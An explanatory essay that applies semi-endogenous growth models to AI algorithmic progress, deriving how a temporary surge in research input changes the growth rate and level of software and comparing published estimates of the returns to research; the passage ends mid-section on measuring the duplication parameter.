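# How a temporary surge in research input affects AI progress in semi-endogenous growth models

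## The growth equation and its parameters

Semi-endogenous growth models explain technological progress by the amount of research behind it. In these models, ideas get harder to find as a technology improves, so each improvement of the same percentage takes more research than the last. Steady progress therefore requires research effort to keep growing, and the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast that effort grows. Economists built these models to explain income growth in rich countries. Researchers have since applied the same equation to individual technologies, including computer chips, chess programs and the algorithms behind AI models.

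A company can temporarily expand its AI research much faster than usual by hiring more people or buying more chips for experiments. Suppose the input to AI research grows unusually fast for a year or two, then returns to its old growth rate while the added researchers and chips stay in place. AI progress might remain fast, or it might slow down again and either keep or lose its gains. The outcome depends on two parameters in one short equation, and understanding it requires distinguishing the level of a technology from its growth rate.

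### Levels, growth rates and log points

The technology here is the software level, A, which measures how good AI algorithms are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) that a given level of capability requires. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, A has tripled. By the paper's figures, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 led to a 700-fold reduction in the training compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

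Logarithms make such factors easier to handle because they turn multiplication into addition. A quantity's growth in log points is the change in its natural logarithm. A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.69 log points, a tripling adds 1.10, and a tenfold rise adds 2.30. A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same number of log points every year. Log points and percentages nearly coincide for small changes (a rise of 5 percent is 0.049 log points), but they differ widely for the large changes common in AI. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is 6.55 log points. Over seven years, that is an average of 0.94 a year, so A rose by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

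Raising the software level, A, is different from raising its growth rate. Suppose A starts at 1 and triples every year. Doubling A on the first day raises its level, but it still triples every year after that. If A instead starts at 1 and quadruples every year, its growth rate is higher.

| Year | Tripling | Doubled at the start, then tripling | Quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
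| 2 | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 64 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 118,098 | 1,048,576 |

The early doubling raises only the level of A, which stays at twice its original path, a lead of seven or eight months. Quadrupling raises the growth rate from 1.10 to 1.39 log points a year. A then overtakes the doubled path during the third year and reaches almost 18 times the original path after ten years.

Economists call the first kind of gain a level effect. Charles Jones, whose work supplies most of the theory, gives schooling as an example in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it. Researchers are then more productive than unschooled workers by a fixed factor, but each generation is no more productive than the one before. While schooling is still lengthening, productivity does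 grow faster than it otherwise would, so during that time a level effect is easy to mistake for a lasting rise in growth.

### Research input

Research input, written R, is the combined quantity of everything that goes into improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues include human researchers, the computing power that runs experiments, and the computing power that runs AI systems doing research. Treating these as one quantity is a simplification that assumes they all interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. This assumption allows historical data on human effort to inform predictions about AI effort.

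The growth rate of R, written n, is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of research spending. If a laboratory spends two thirds of its research budget on experimental compute growing at 1.2 log points a year, and one third on staff growing at 0.6, its research input grows at 1.0 log points a year. These weights are right if the laboratory spends its money where it produces the most progress. Otherwise, they reflect only its managers' beliefs about which spending produces the most progress.

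When AI systems do research, their usefulness depends on A, so R depends partly on the progress it drives. The basic model omits this feedback loop and takes the path of R as given.

### The equation, term by term

The model consists of one equation:

growth rate of A = theta × R^lambda × A^(−beta)

The left-hand side is the rate at which A increases divided by A, which gives progress in log points per year. On the right-hand side, theta is a constant that makes the units of R and A compatible. A larger theta raises the whole path of A but does not affect its long-run growth rate.

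The term R^lambda determines how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once. Doubling research input doubles the growth rate if the duplication parameter, lambda, is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if lambda is 0.5. Values below 1 allow for duplication, as when several teams try the same idea in parallel or wait for the same earlier result.

The term A^(−beta) represents ideas getting harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^beta, which is 2 if the difficulty parameter, beta, is 1 and about 1.41 if it is 0.5. If beta is zero, the same effort yields the same percentage improvement at any level of technology.

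Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is an example of a positive beta. According to Jones's survey, chip density grew at a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or 2.9 log points. Density rose about 14 log points over four decades. If lambda is 1, a constant growth rate means that the 2.9 log points of extra effort offset beta times the 14 log points of progress, so beta is about 0.2.

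Much of the literature writes the equation in another form, for the absolute amount of new technology per year instead of the percentage:

increase in A per year = theta × R^lambda × A^phi, where phi = 1 − beta

The second form is the first with both sides multiplied by A. There, the sign of phi shows whether past discoveries help or hinder a researcher in absolute terms. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls a positive phi "standing on shoulders" and compares a negative phi to a fishing pond in which each fish is harder to catch than the one before.

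Ideas can get harder to find even when phi is positive. Suppose beta and phi are both 0.5, and a team raises A by 0.5 a year when A is 1. Once A reaches 4, the same team adds twice as much, 1.0 a year, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate falls from 50 to 25 percent. Moore's Law, with a phi of 0.8, is another example. For the productivity of the US economy as a whole, the 2021 survey puts beta near 3 and phi near −2 (again with a lambda of 1), so even the absolute improvements are getting harder to make.

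### Balanced growth

A balanced growth path is a state in which A grows at a constant rate. To find that rate, take logarithms of the growth equation and ask how each term changes over time:

change in ln(growth rate of A) per year = lambda × n − beta × (growth rate of A)

On a balanced growth path the left-hand side is zero, and so:

growth rate of A = (lambda / beta) × n = r × n

The returns to research, r, equal lambda divided by beta. If research input grows by 1.10 log points a year and r is 1, the software level also grows by 1.10 log points a year, so both triple annually. Cunningham and colleagues use these values in a rough calibration for AI.

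The first of the two lines shows why the balanced growth path is stable. When A grows faster than r × n, the second term outweighs the first and growth slows. When A grows more slowly than that, growth picks up. On the balanced growth path, r equals the growth of A divided by the growth of R, and Cunningham and colleagues propose to estimate it that way. Away from the path, this ratio no longer equals r. If n doubled tomorrow, A would at first keep growing at its old rate, so the ratio would be half the true r.

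Solving the growth equation for A itself gives the level along a balanced growth path:

A = (theta / (r × n))^(1/beta) × R^r

In the long run, 1 percent more research input raises A by r percent. If R doubles relative to its former path and then grows at the old rate n, the software level eventually reaches 2^r times what it would have been, and its growth rate returns to its original value. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives the equivalent result for a whole economy, where putting a larger share of the workforce in research temporarily speeds up growth and raises income in the long run but does not change the long-run growth rate.

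Lambda and beta also matter separately. Whether both are 1 or both are 0.5, r is 1 and doubling R has the same eventual effect on A. But if both are 1, the growth rate of A doubles immediately, whereas if both are 0.5, it initially rises by only 41 percent and A takes longer to reach its new path.

If R stops growing, n is zero and the balanced growth rate is zero too. Progress continues, but it is no longer exponential. With constant research input, and an initial growth rate g, the equation has an exact solution:

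A after t years / A today = (1 + beta × g × t)^(1/beta)

With a constant research team, an initial growth rate of 1.10 log points a year and a beta of 1, the first doubling of A takes 11 months, the second 22 and the third 44, because each doubling requires twice as much work as the last. After ten years A has risen 12-fold, compared with 59,049-fold if it had kept tripling every year, and its growth rate has fallen to 0.09 log points a year. With a beta of 0.5, growth declines more slowly and A rises 42-fold over the decade. Any positive beta eventually slows growth in this way, and only exponentially growing research input can offset the rising difficulty.

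The same reasoning guides the choice of what A should measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends the equation for cases in which exponentially growing input should eventually produce exponential growth in A. The compute saving from better algorithms can keep growing exponentially, but a benchmark score cannot because it is capped at 100 percent. Erdil and colleagues also use compute savings to measure progress in the chess engine Stockfish, by how much less computation the engine needs to play equally well.

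### The origin of the model in Romer and Jones

The equation goes back to Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which made research by profit-seeking firms the source of economic growth. Romer starts from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use a design at the same time, so every researcher can draw on the entire stock of knowledge. He argued that an engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer did a century ago because there is more knowledge to build on. In his model, the number of new designs per year is proportional to both the human capital in research and A, which corresponds to lambda = 1 and beta = 0 in the present notation.

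A research workforce of constant size therefore sustains constant exponential growth forever, and doubling the workforce permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged how much depends on the exact proportionality to A, remarking that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He considered it an empirical question whether they eventually would.

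In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that data from industrialised economies contradict the predicted link between the scale of research and the rate of growth. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model, which amounts to letting beta be positive. Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969 had already derived long-run growth in income per person from population growth. Nordhaus called this a "peculiar result", as Jones recounts in *Growth and Ideas*.

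The modified theory is called "semi-endogenous" because growth still comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, chiefly population growth. The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, so the number of researchers eventually can grow no faster than the population. AI research is a small part of the economy, so its input is not tied to population growth over a few years. In AI research, n depends on budgets, hiring and the supply of chips, and it can rise and fall within months.

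## Growth and level during and after a surge

Suppose a laboratory's research input triples every year. Its input growth, n0, is then ln 3, or 1.10 log points a year, and if r is 1, its software level also triples every year. For one year, the laboratory doubles its input growth (n1 is 2 ln 3, or 2.20 log points), so its research input rises ninefold. Afterwards, input goes back to tripling annually, but the laboratory keeps the researchers and chips it added, so its research input stays three times what it would otherwise have been.

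In the model, the growth rate of the software level rises gradually during the surge, peaks on its last day at less than twice the normal rate, and falls back towards normal over the following years. The software level stays permanently above its baseline path and ends up three times as high, which amounts to a lead of one year.

An r of 1 is close to the 1.07 that Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli divides the growth in AI output per unit of compute, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth in research labour at leading laboratories, 0.86. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. These two growth rates determine only r, the ratio of lambda to beta, so it helps to compare two cases with an r of 1, one in which lambda and beta are both 1 and one in which both are 0.5.

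### Why growth climbs and then falls back

Write g for the growth rate of the software level. The line that gave the balanced growth rate then reads:

d(ln g)/dt = lambda × n − beta × g

The term lambda × n is how much expanding research input speeds up growth. The term beta × g is how much growth slows because ideas get harder to find, and it is larger when the software level rises faster. On the baseline path the two terms cancel. If lambda and beta are both 1, each term is 1.10 log points a year.

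On the first day of the surge, the push doubles to 2.20 while the drag is still 1.10. Growth therefore starts to rise, and would double in about seven and a half months if the drag stayed the same. It does not jump, because progress depends on the research input a laboratory has, and a laboratory that doubles its hiring rate has hardly any more staff the next day.

The drag increases as growth picks up. By the end of the year the drag has reached 1.98, and growth is rising at only 0.22 log points a year. The surge then ends and the push drops back to 1.10. The drag is still 1.98, so growth immediately begins to fall, at 0.88 log points a year. One year later the drag is down to 1.29 and the fall has slowed to 0.19 log points a year.

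Growth peaks at the end of the surge, however long the surge lasts. It rises throughout the surge because it is below r × n1, the balanced rate for the faster input growth, and falls afterward because it is above r × n0.

In *Theories of Endogenous Growth*, a coursebook chapter for economics students, Parker (2014) graphs this by plotting the rate at which g changes against g. The curve is a parabola that rises from zero, then falls and crosses the horizontal axis at r × n. The surge moves the crossing from 1.10 to 2.20, so the laboratory's growth rate is to the left of the crossing and rises. When the surge ends, the crossing moves back to 1.10, so the growth rate is to the right of it and falls.

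Textbooks usually treat a sudden increase in research instead. In *Introduction to Economic Growth*, Jones and Vollrath consider a subsidy that permanently raises the share of the population doing research, with lambda and beta both set to 1. Research input jumps in their example, and growth jumps with it before declining to its old rate. If the laboratory tripled its research input overnight instead of building up the same lead over a year, its growth rate would also triple overnight, but would fall to 29 percent above normal within a year.

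The acceleration in a surge depends on the laboratory adding input faster than before, and it turns into a slowdown as soon as the faster expansion stops. It can look like the start of a runaway process, but it is not self-sustaining as Cunningham and colleagues define the term, because a self-sustaining acceleration continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute.

### The growth rate at each moment

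The equation for g becomes easy to solve if one works with 1/g, the time that one log point of progress takes at the current rate. The rate of change of 1/g is:

d(1/g)/dt = beta − lambda × n × (1/g)

If n is constant, 1/g moves towards beta / (lambda × n), which is 1 / (r × n), and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at the rate lambda × n. When the surge begins, 1/g equals 1 / (r × n0), and it moves towards 1 / (r × n1). Inverting the result gives the growth rate t years into the surge:

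g(t) = r n1 / (1 + (n1/n0 − 1) e^(−lambda n1 t))

In the example, n1/n0 − 1 is 1. If lambda is 1, the exponential term falls to one ninth over the year, so growth at the end of the surge is 2.20 divided by 1.11, or 1.98 log points a year, which is 1.8 times the normal rate. If lambda is 0.5, the exponential term falls only to one third, and growth peaks at 1.65 log points a year, or 1.5 times the normal rate. If the surge never ended, growth would approach twice its normal rate in both cases.

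After the surge, 1/g starts from its value at that moment, 1/gD, and returns to 1 / (r × n0). With s for the years since the surge ended, the growth rate is:

g(s) = r n0 / (1 − (1 − r n0/gD) e^(−lambda n0 s))

If lambda is 1, the term subtracted in the denominator is 0.444 when the surge ends and shrinks to a third every year. It is 0.148 after one year and 0.049 after two, which puts growth 17 percent and then 5 percent above normal. If lambda is 0.5, the term starts at 0.333 and takes two years to shrink to a third. Growth is then 24 percent above normal after one year and 12.5 percent after two. With the lower lambda, growth peaks at a lower rate and returns to normal more slowly.

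Both solutions are special cases of a formula in the appendix to Jones's 2021 survey. The formula describes growth from any starting rate when research input grows at a constant rate. The solution for the surge starts from r × n0 with input growing at n1, and the solution for the years after it starts from gD with input growing at n0.

### The sum of the extra growth

The total effect on the software level follows from the equation for d(ln g)/dt without these solutions. We can integrate both sides over a period that starts just before the surge and ends long after it. Growth is r × n0 at the beginning and practically r × n0 again at the end, so the changes in ln g add up to zero. Lambda times the total growth of research input therefore equals beta times the total growth of the software level, so the software level gains r log points for every log point that research input gains.

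The surge adds (n1 − n0) × D log points to research input, compared with the baseline. It follows that:

sum of all extra growth = r (n1 − n0) D

level gain in the long run = e^(r (n1 − n0) D)

In the example, the extra growth adds up to 1.10 log points, so the level gain approaches a factor of 3, as the balanced growth path implies for a lasting tripling of research input.

A large part of the gain arrives after the surge is over. Adding up the same equation from the start of the surge to its end, and no further, gives the amount outstanding at that moment, in log points:

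gain still to come = (1/beta) ln(gD / (r n0))

If lambda and beta are both 1, the gain still to come when the surge ends is ln 1.8, or 0.59 log points out of a total of 1.10. If both are 0.5, it is twice ln 1.5, or 0.81 log points. Between half and three quarters of the eventual gain therefore arrives after the surge. A manager who assessed the expansion on the day it ended would find the software level 67 percent above its baseline path in the first case and 33 percent in the second, compared with an eventual 200 percent in both.

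The sum depends only on how much research input the laboratory ends up with relative to its baseline, so the speed of the build-up makes no difference in the long run. If lambda and beta are again both 1, the sum is the same whether the laboratory reaches three times its baseline input overnight, over one year, or over two years at a steady pace.

| Time taken to reach three times baseline input | Peak growth relative to normal | Level gain two years after the start | Level gain in the long run |
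|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 3.00 | 2.78 | 3 |
| One year | 1.80 | 2.56 | 3 |
| Two years | 1.47 | 2.04 | 3 |

If a laboratory adds researchers and chips more slowly, growth peaks at a lower rate and the gain comes later, but the total gain is no smaller. The gain fades if the laboratory later loses the extra researchers and chips.

It also depends on the software level not depreciating. Parker makes the same assumption about technical knowledge in general, and writes that an economy without research "does not slide backwards; it merely fails to progress". One historical exception is the water clock that Su Sung built in China in 1094. Only he knew how to build it, and later generations lost the technology. AI laboratories keep their algorithms in code and documentation, which makes such a loss less likely.

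### A lead of one year

A level gain is easier to interpret as a lead in time. On the baseline path the software level grows by r × n0 log points a year. To make up a gain of r (n1 − n0) D log points, it therefore needs:

long-run lead in years = (n1 − n0) D / n0

The returns to research cancel out. In the example the lead is one year for any value of r, because a higher r raises the gain from the surge and the normal pace of progress in the same proportion. At the ends of Tadepalli's interval, 0.45 and 2.52, the level gain would tend to 1.64 and 15.9 respectively, yet the technology would be one year ahead in either case. (This holds while research input follows a given path and does not itself respond to better AI.)

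A surge eventually moves technology ahead by the same amount of time as research input. During the surge year, research input rises ninefold, which would normally take two years, so from then on the laboratory has the input it would otherwise have had a year later. Its software level gradually approaches the level it would otherwise have had a year later. Starting from 1, the software level develops as follows.

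| Years since the surge began | Baseline | Surge, lambda = beta = 1 | Surge, lambda = beta = 0.5 | Baseline one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 23 | 17.6 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 77 | 64 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 239 | 213 | 243 |
| 5 | 243 | 725 | 676 | 729 |

If lambda and beta are both 1, the software level after the surge is always exactly 4 below the baseline one year later. The reason lies in another result from the appendix by Jones. For any history of research input, the growth equation gives:

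A^beta = A0^beta + beta × theta × (sum of R^lambda over time)

A0 is the starting software level. With both parameters equal to 1, the software level is a running total of all research to date. On the baseline path, research adds 2 in the first year and 6 in the second, or 8 in all. The surge compresses those two years of expansion into one. The laboratory passes through the same sizes but spends half as long at each, so its research adds only 4. From then on it does each year's research a year early, and its software level stays 4 below the level the baseline reaches a year later. This shortfall is large relative to a software level of 9 but negligible relative to 729.

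The yearly additions also explain how a permanent increase in research can leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. The software level rises by 18 instead of 6 in the second year, by 54 instead of 18 in the third, and by three times as much as on the baseline path in every later year. The growth rate still returns to normal because it is the yearly addition divided by the software level, and that level also approaches three times its baseline.

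The delay also affects comparisons between calendar years. With both parameters at 1, the software level rises 5-fold in the surge year and 4.6-fold in the year after, compared with 3-fold normally. With both at 0.5, it rises 4-fold in the surge year and 4.4-fold in the year after, so there is more progress in the year after the surge than in the surge year. This is consistent with growth peaking on the last day of the surge, because growth is close to normal for the first few months of the surge and well above normal for most of the following year.

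The example assumes that the laboratory started on a balanced growth path. Real AI laboratories may not be on one, given how much their budgets have changed in recent years. This affects only the timing of the level gain. After the surge, R^lambda is a fixed multiple of its baseline value, and as long as research input keeps growing, the research done after the surge eventually outweighs all earlier research in the running total. Suppose the software level were growing at half its balanced rate when the surge began, again with both parameters equal to 1. The level gain would be 1.5 at the end of the surge instead of 1.67, and 2.4 a year later instead of 2.56, but it would still tend to 3.

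A surge gives a longer lead where research input normally grows slowly, because n0 is in the denominator. In what Jones calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation for the United States since the 1950s, he assumes that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year and infers that the share of people doing research has risen by about 2 percent a year. The 2 percent depends on an assumed value for the returns to research. Each year of such an expansion adds two years to the lead, so fifty years of it would put research input a century ahead of where labour force growth alone would have taken it. At an AI laboratory that already triples its input every year, even a very fast expansion gives a lead of only months or a few years by the same formula.

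### An equation for the level gain

The level gain has its own equation, which is simpler than the one for growth. Let x be the level gain and m the ratio of research input to its baseline. Dividing the growth equation on the actual path by the same equation on the baseline path gives:

g / (r n0) = m^lambda / x^beta

Growth is above normal whenever the extra research input outweighs the extra difficulty. With both parameters equal to 1, the laboratory ends the surge with three times its baseline input. Its software is then 1.67 times as advanced, and therefore 1.67 times as hard to improve, so growth peaks at 3/1.67, or 1.8 times its normal rate. Growth returns to normal once the software is three times as advanced, because the extra difficulty then fully offsets the extra input.

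The logarithm of x rises at the rate g − r n0, the amount by which growth exceeds its normal rate. Writing u for x^beta and substituting the ratio above gives:

du/dt = lambda n0 (m^lambda − u)

The quantity u moves toward m^lambda at a speed proportional to the difference between them. During the surge m^lambda rises, and afterwards it stays constant while u catches up. In the example, with lambda at 1, m rises from 1 to 3 during the surge while u rises from 1 to only 1.67. The remaining gap of 1.33 between u and m then shrinks by two-thirds every year (a half-life of 7.6 months). The gap is 0.44 one year after the surge, so the level gain is 2.56, and 0.15 after two years, so the level gain is 2.85.

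If lambda and beta are both 0.5, u is the square root of the level gain, and it moves towards the square root of 3 (1.73). It reaches 1.15 at the end of the surge. The remaining gap of 0.58 then takes two years to shrink to a third of its size. Squaring u gives a level gain of 1.33 at the end of the surge, 1.96 one year later and 2.37 after two years.

| Years since the surge began | Input relative to baseline | Growth relative to normal, lambda = beta = 1 | Level gain, lambda = beta = 1 | Growth relative to normal, lambda = beta = 0.5 | Level gain, lambda = beta = 0.5 |
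|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| 1 (surge ends) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 2.56 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 2.85 | 1.13 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.02 | 2.95 | 1.07 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 | 1.04 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 |

When both parameters are 1, the laboratory has 73 percent more research input than its baseline halfway through the surge and progresses 50 percent faster than normal. This faster progress has had little time to accumulate, so the software level is only 15 percent above baseline. At the end of the surge, growth peaks and the software level is 67 percent above baseline, a lead of about five and a half months. Over the next year, growth falls most of the way back to normal but stays above it, so the lead increases to ten months.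 Two years after the surge, growth is 5 percent above normal and the lead is more than eleven months. In later years, growth is practically normal and the software level stays at about three times its baseline.

When both parameters are 0.5, extra researchers get in each other's way more, so growth responds less to the same expansion. Halfway through the surge, growth is 27 percent above normal and the software level is 8 percent ahead. At the end of the surge, the lead is only about three months. Growth is then closer to normal than in the other case, but it stays above normal for longer. The lead is just over seven months one year after the surge and eleven months four years after it, when growth is still 4 percent above normal.

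Growth does not dip below normal after the surge in either case, because u approaches m^lambda from below and never overshoots it. Some related models behave differently. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy with physical capital in which knowledge becomes obsolete and technology advances in discrete periods. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, technology can overshoot its balanced path, fall below it and keep oscillating. The paper describes the parameter values behind its more complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, not as estimates. It also proves that the economy converges from any starting point if existing knowledge does not hinder discovery on balance and returns diminish strongly enough. With beta at 1 or below, past progress does not reduce the absolute amount a researcher adds, so the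 example lacks the conditions for oscillation.

Beta does not appear in the equation for u, so for a given path of research input, lambda alone determines how far growth rises above normal and how quickly it returns. Beta only determines how large a level gain a given u represents. For example, if lambda is 1 and beta is 0.5, r is 2. Growth relative to normal is then the same in every year as when both parameters are 1, with a peak of 1.8, but each level gain is the square of the gain in that case: 2.78 at the end of the surge, 6.53 a year later and 9 in the long run.

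## How large the gain is and how long the transition lasts

The returns to research, r, determine the eventual size of the level gain. How quickly growth returns to normal depends on lambda × n0, the duplication parameter times normal input growth.

### Half-lives for growth

Jones measures the length of the transition by a half-life, the time in which growth moves halfway from its initial rate, g0, to its steady rate, g*:

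half-life of the gap in growth = (1 / (beta × g*)) × ln((g0 + g*) / g0)

He applies the formula to an economy whose productivity grows at a steady rate of 1 percent a year, roughly the US average over the last half century. This gives the following half-lives, in years.

| beta | Starting from 2 percent growth | Starting from 4 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 112 |
| 1 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
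| 5 | 8 | 4 |

A large gap halves faster than a small one, because when a technology improves faster, further improvements also get harder more quickly. With a beta of 1, growth takes 22 years to fall from 4 to 2.5 percent but 41 years to fall from 2 to 1.5 percent. For a very small gap, the logarithm in the formula is ln 2, and the half-life is 69 years.

The transition is shorter in the table's rows with a higher beta because those rows also assume faster growth in research input. On a balanced growth path, beta × g* equals lambda × n. If lambda is 1 and the steady rate is 1 percent, research input grows by only 0.2 percent a year with a beta of 0.2, but by 5 percent a year with a beta of 5.

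The 0.2 comes from Moore's Law, where chip density grew by 35 percent a year rather than 1 percent, so beta × g* was about 0.07. With that value, growth at twice the steady rate would fall halfway back to that rate in about six years instead of 203. Jones notes that a higher steady rate would shorten the half-lives.

A transition can last longer than a career when research input grows slowly. In Jones's rough calculation for the United States, research input has grown by 3 percent a year since the 1950s but the labour force by 1 percent, and r is one third. If the share of people doing research stopped rising, growth from new ideas would eventually fall from 1 percent a year to a third of a percent. With a lambda of 1, the first half of that fall would take 29 years.

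Because these transitions are so slow, level effects can account for most growth for generations. Jones attributes only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth in income per person since 1950 to population growth, the only source that can last in his model. He attributes the rest to longer schooling, more people in work, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research.

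### Half-lives in AI research

Research input at AI laboratories grows about a hundred times as fast as the US labour force. Tadepalli puts staff growth at 0.86 log points a year, and the running example assumes 1.10. For small gaps, in growth or in level, the half-life is:

half-life of a small gap = ln 2 / (lambda × n0)

This gives 0.6 years if lambda is 1 and input grows by 1.10 log points a year, and 1.6 years if lambda is 0.5 and input grows by 0.86.

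A lower lambda lengthens the half-life. It means that parallel work overlaps more, so extra input speeds up progress less, and the rising difficulty that balances this input is also weaker. Suppose growth is 10 percent above normal after a surge. Ideas then get harder to find 10 percent faster than growing input can offset, so the growth rate falls by 0.1 × lambda × n0 log points a year, where n0 is input growth. If n0 is 1.10, the growth rate falls by 0.11 log points a year when lambda is 1, but by only 0.055 when lambda is 0.5.

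Growth is far above normal when the example surge ends, so it initially falls faster than the small-gap formula implies. The next table gives the times in years. Its last row uses a lambda of 0.39, an estimate from computer chess.

| lambda | Half-life of a small gap, input growth 1.10 | Half-life of a small gap, input growth 0.86 | Growth falls halfway back after the example surge | Growth comes within 5 percent of normal |
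|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The software level takes longer to rise than growth takes to fall. If lambda and beta are both 1, growth falls halfway back to normal in about five months, but the software level takes almost eight months to close half of the remaining gap to three times its baseline. If both are 0.5, these times are eleven and seventeen months.

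### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data for estimating r come from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into compute savings, counting a gain of 100 Elo points as a doubling. For research input, they used the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, where contributors try out changes to the engine. They fitted a version of the growth equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, since a switch to neural networks in 2020 improved Stockfish abruptly. The best fit has an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

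There is statistical evidence that the number of tests affects progress (p = 0.004), a check that many measures of research input fail. The direction of cause and effect is less certain, because contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that would separate this effect from the effect of tests on progress, but did not find one.

The estimates for four other kinds of software use only an average rate of progress over a period of years, compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on prior assumptions about the parameters. The median r is 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning (measured by how little experience a system needs to learn a task), 1.08 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), and 3.54 for programs that solve logical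 formulas.

Tadepalli also collects estimates of r from two articles about whether AI research could accelerate itself. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at 1.2 based on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

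The table applies the estimates closest to AI, and the one for chess, to a laboratory that ends up with three times its baseline input.

| Estimate | r | Range | Long-run level gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.4) |
| AI output per unit of compute, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 3.2 (1.6 to 16) |
| Computer vision, Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 3.7 (1.6 to 52) |
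| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 4.0 (2.2 to 9.9) |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 4.8 (2.5 to 14) |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 5.7 (1.7 to 57) |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 8.0 (3.2 to 34) |

The central estimates imply a level gain between 2.5 and 8. The ranges are much wider and not strictly comparable, since some are 90 percent intervals and others are 95 percent intervals. The lead in time is still one year in every row.

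Part of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli's calculation uses 0.92 log points a year, a weighted average of four measurements. Half the weight goes to the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which is 1.17 log points a year. Savings in training compute for language models (0.99) and image classifiers (0.92) get a sixth each, as does the contribution from language-model innovations that help equally at any scale (0.09). Dividing each figure by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10 respectively.

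With an r of 0.10, tripled input would eventually raise the software level by only 12 percent. This low r applies only to gains that do not depend on larger training runs, because it leaves out innovations that save more compute as training runs grow. In the study behind the figure, those innovations account for a 2,700-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, and everything else for a 2.6-fold saving.

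The choice of research input affects the estimate of r as much. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum puts algorithmic progress at about 1.1 log points a year, staff growth at 0.85 and growth in experimental compute at 1.3. If staff is the only input, r is 1.29. If compute has a weight of two thirds, research input grows by 1.15 log points a year and r is 0.96.

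The r of 1.29 comes from a period in which compute grew along with staff, so it reflects the effect of more chips as well as more researchers. If a laboratory triples its staff relative to baseline but adds no extra compute, an r of 1.29 for staff predicts a level gain of 4.1. In the combined measure, research input rises by a factor of only 1.44, and an r of 0.96 predicts a level gain of 1.4. The lower prediction is more credible for a surge made up mostly of hiring if experiments account for two thirds of research input.

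Most of the estimates for AI also divide one growth rate by another, which gives the true r only on a balanced growth path. For the chess engine Stockfish, this method gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. Stockfish was improving by 55 percent a year, much faster than its input growth of 23 percent could have sustained at the fitted r.

The unit of measurement also affects r. Tadepalli points out that the technology level has no natural units. If researchers measured software by the square of its compute savings, its measured growth rate and r would both double, even though nothing in the laboratory had changed. An estimate of r therefore predicts gains only in the measure of software used to estimate it. The half-life doesn't depend on this choice, because growth would take just as long to return to normal.

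### Why lambda is harder to measure

An estimate of the half-life requires lambda on its own, and the ratio of growth rates does not supply it. In logarithms, the growth equation is:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln(theta) + lambda × ln(R) − beta × ln(A)

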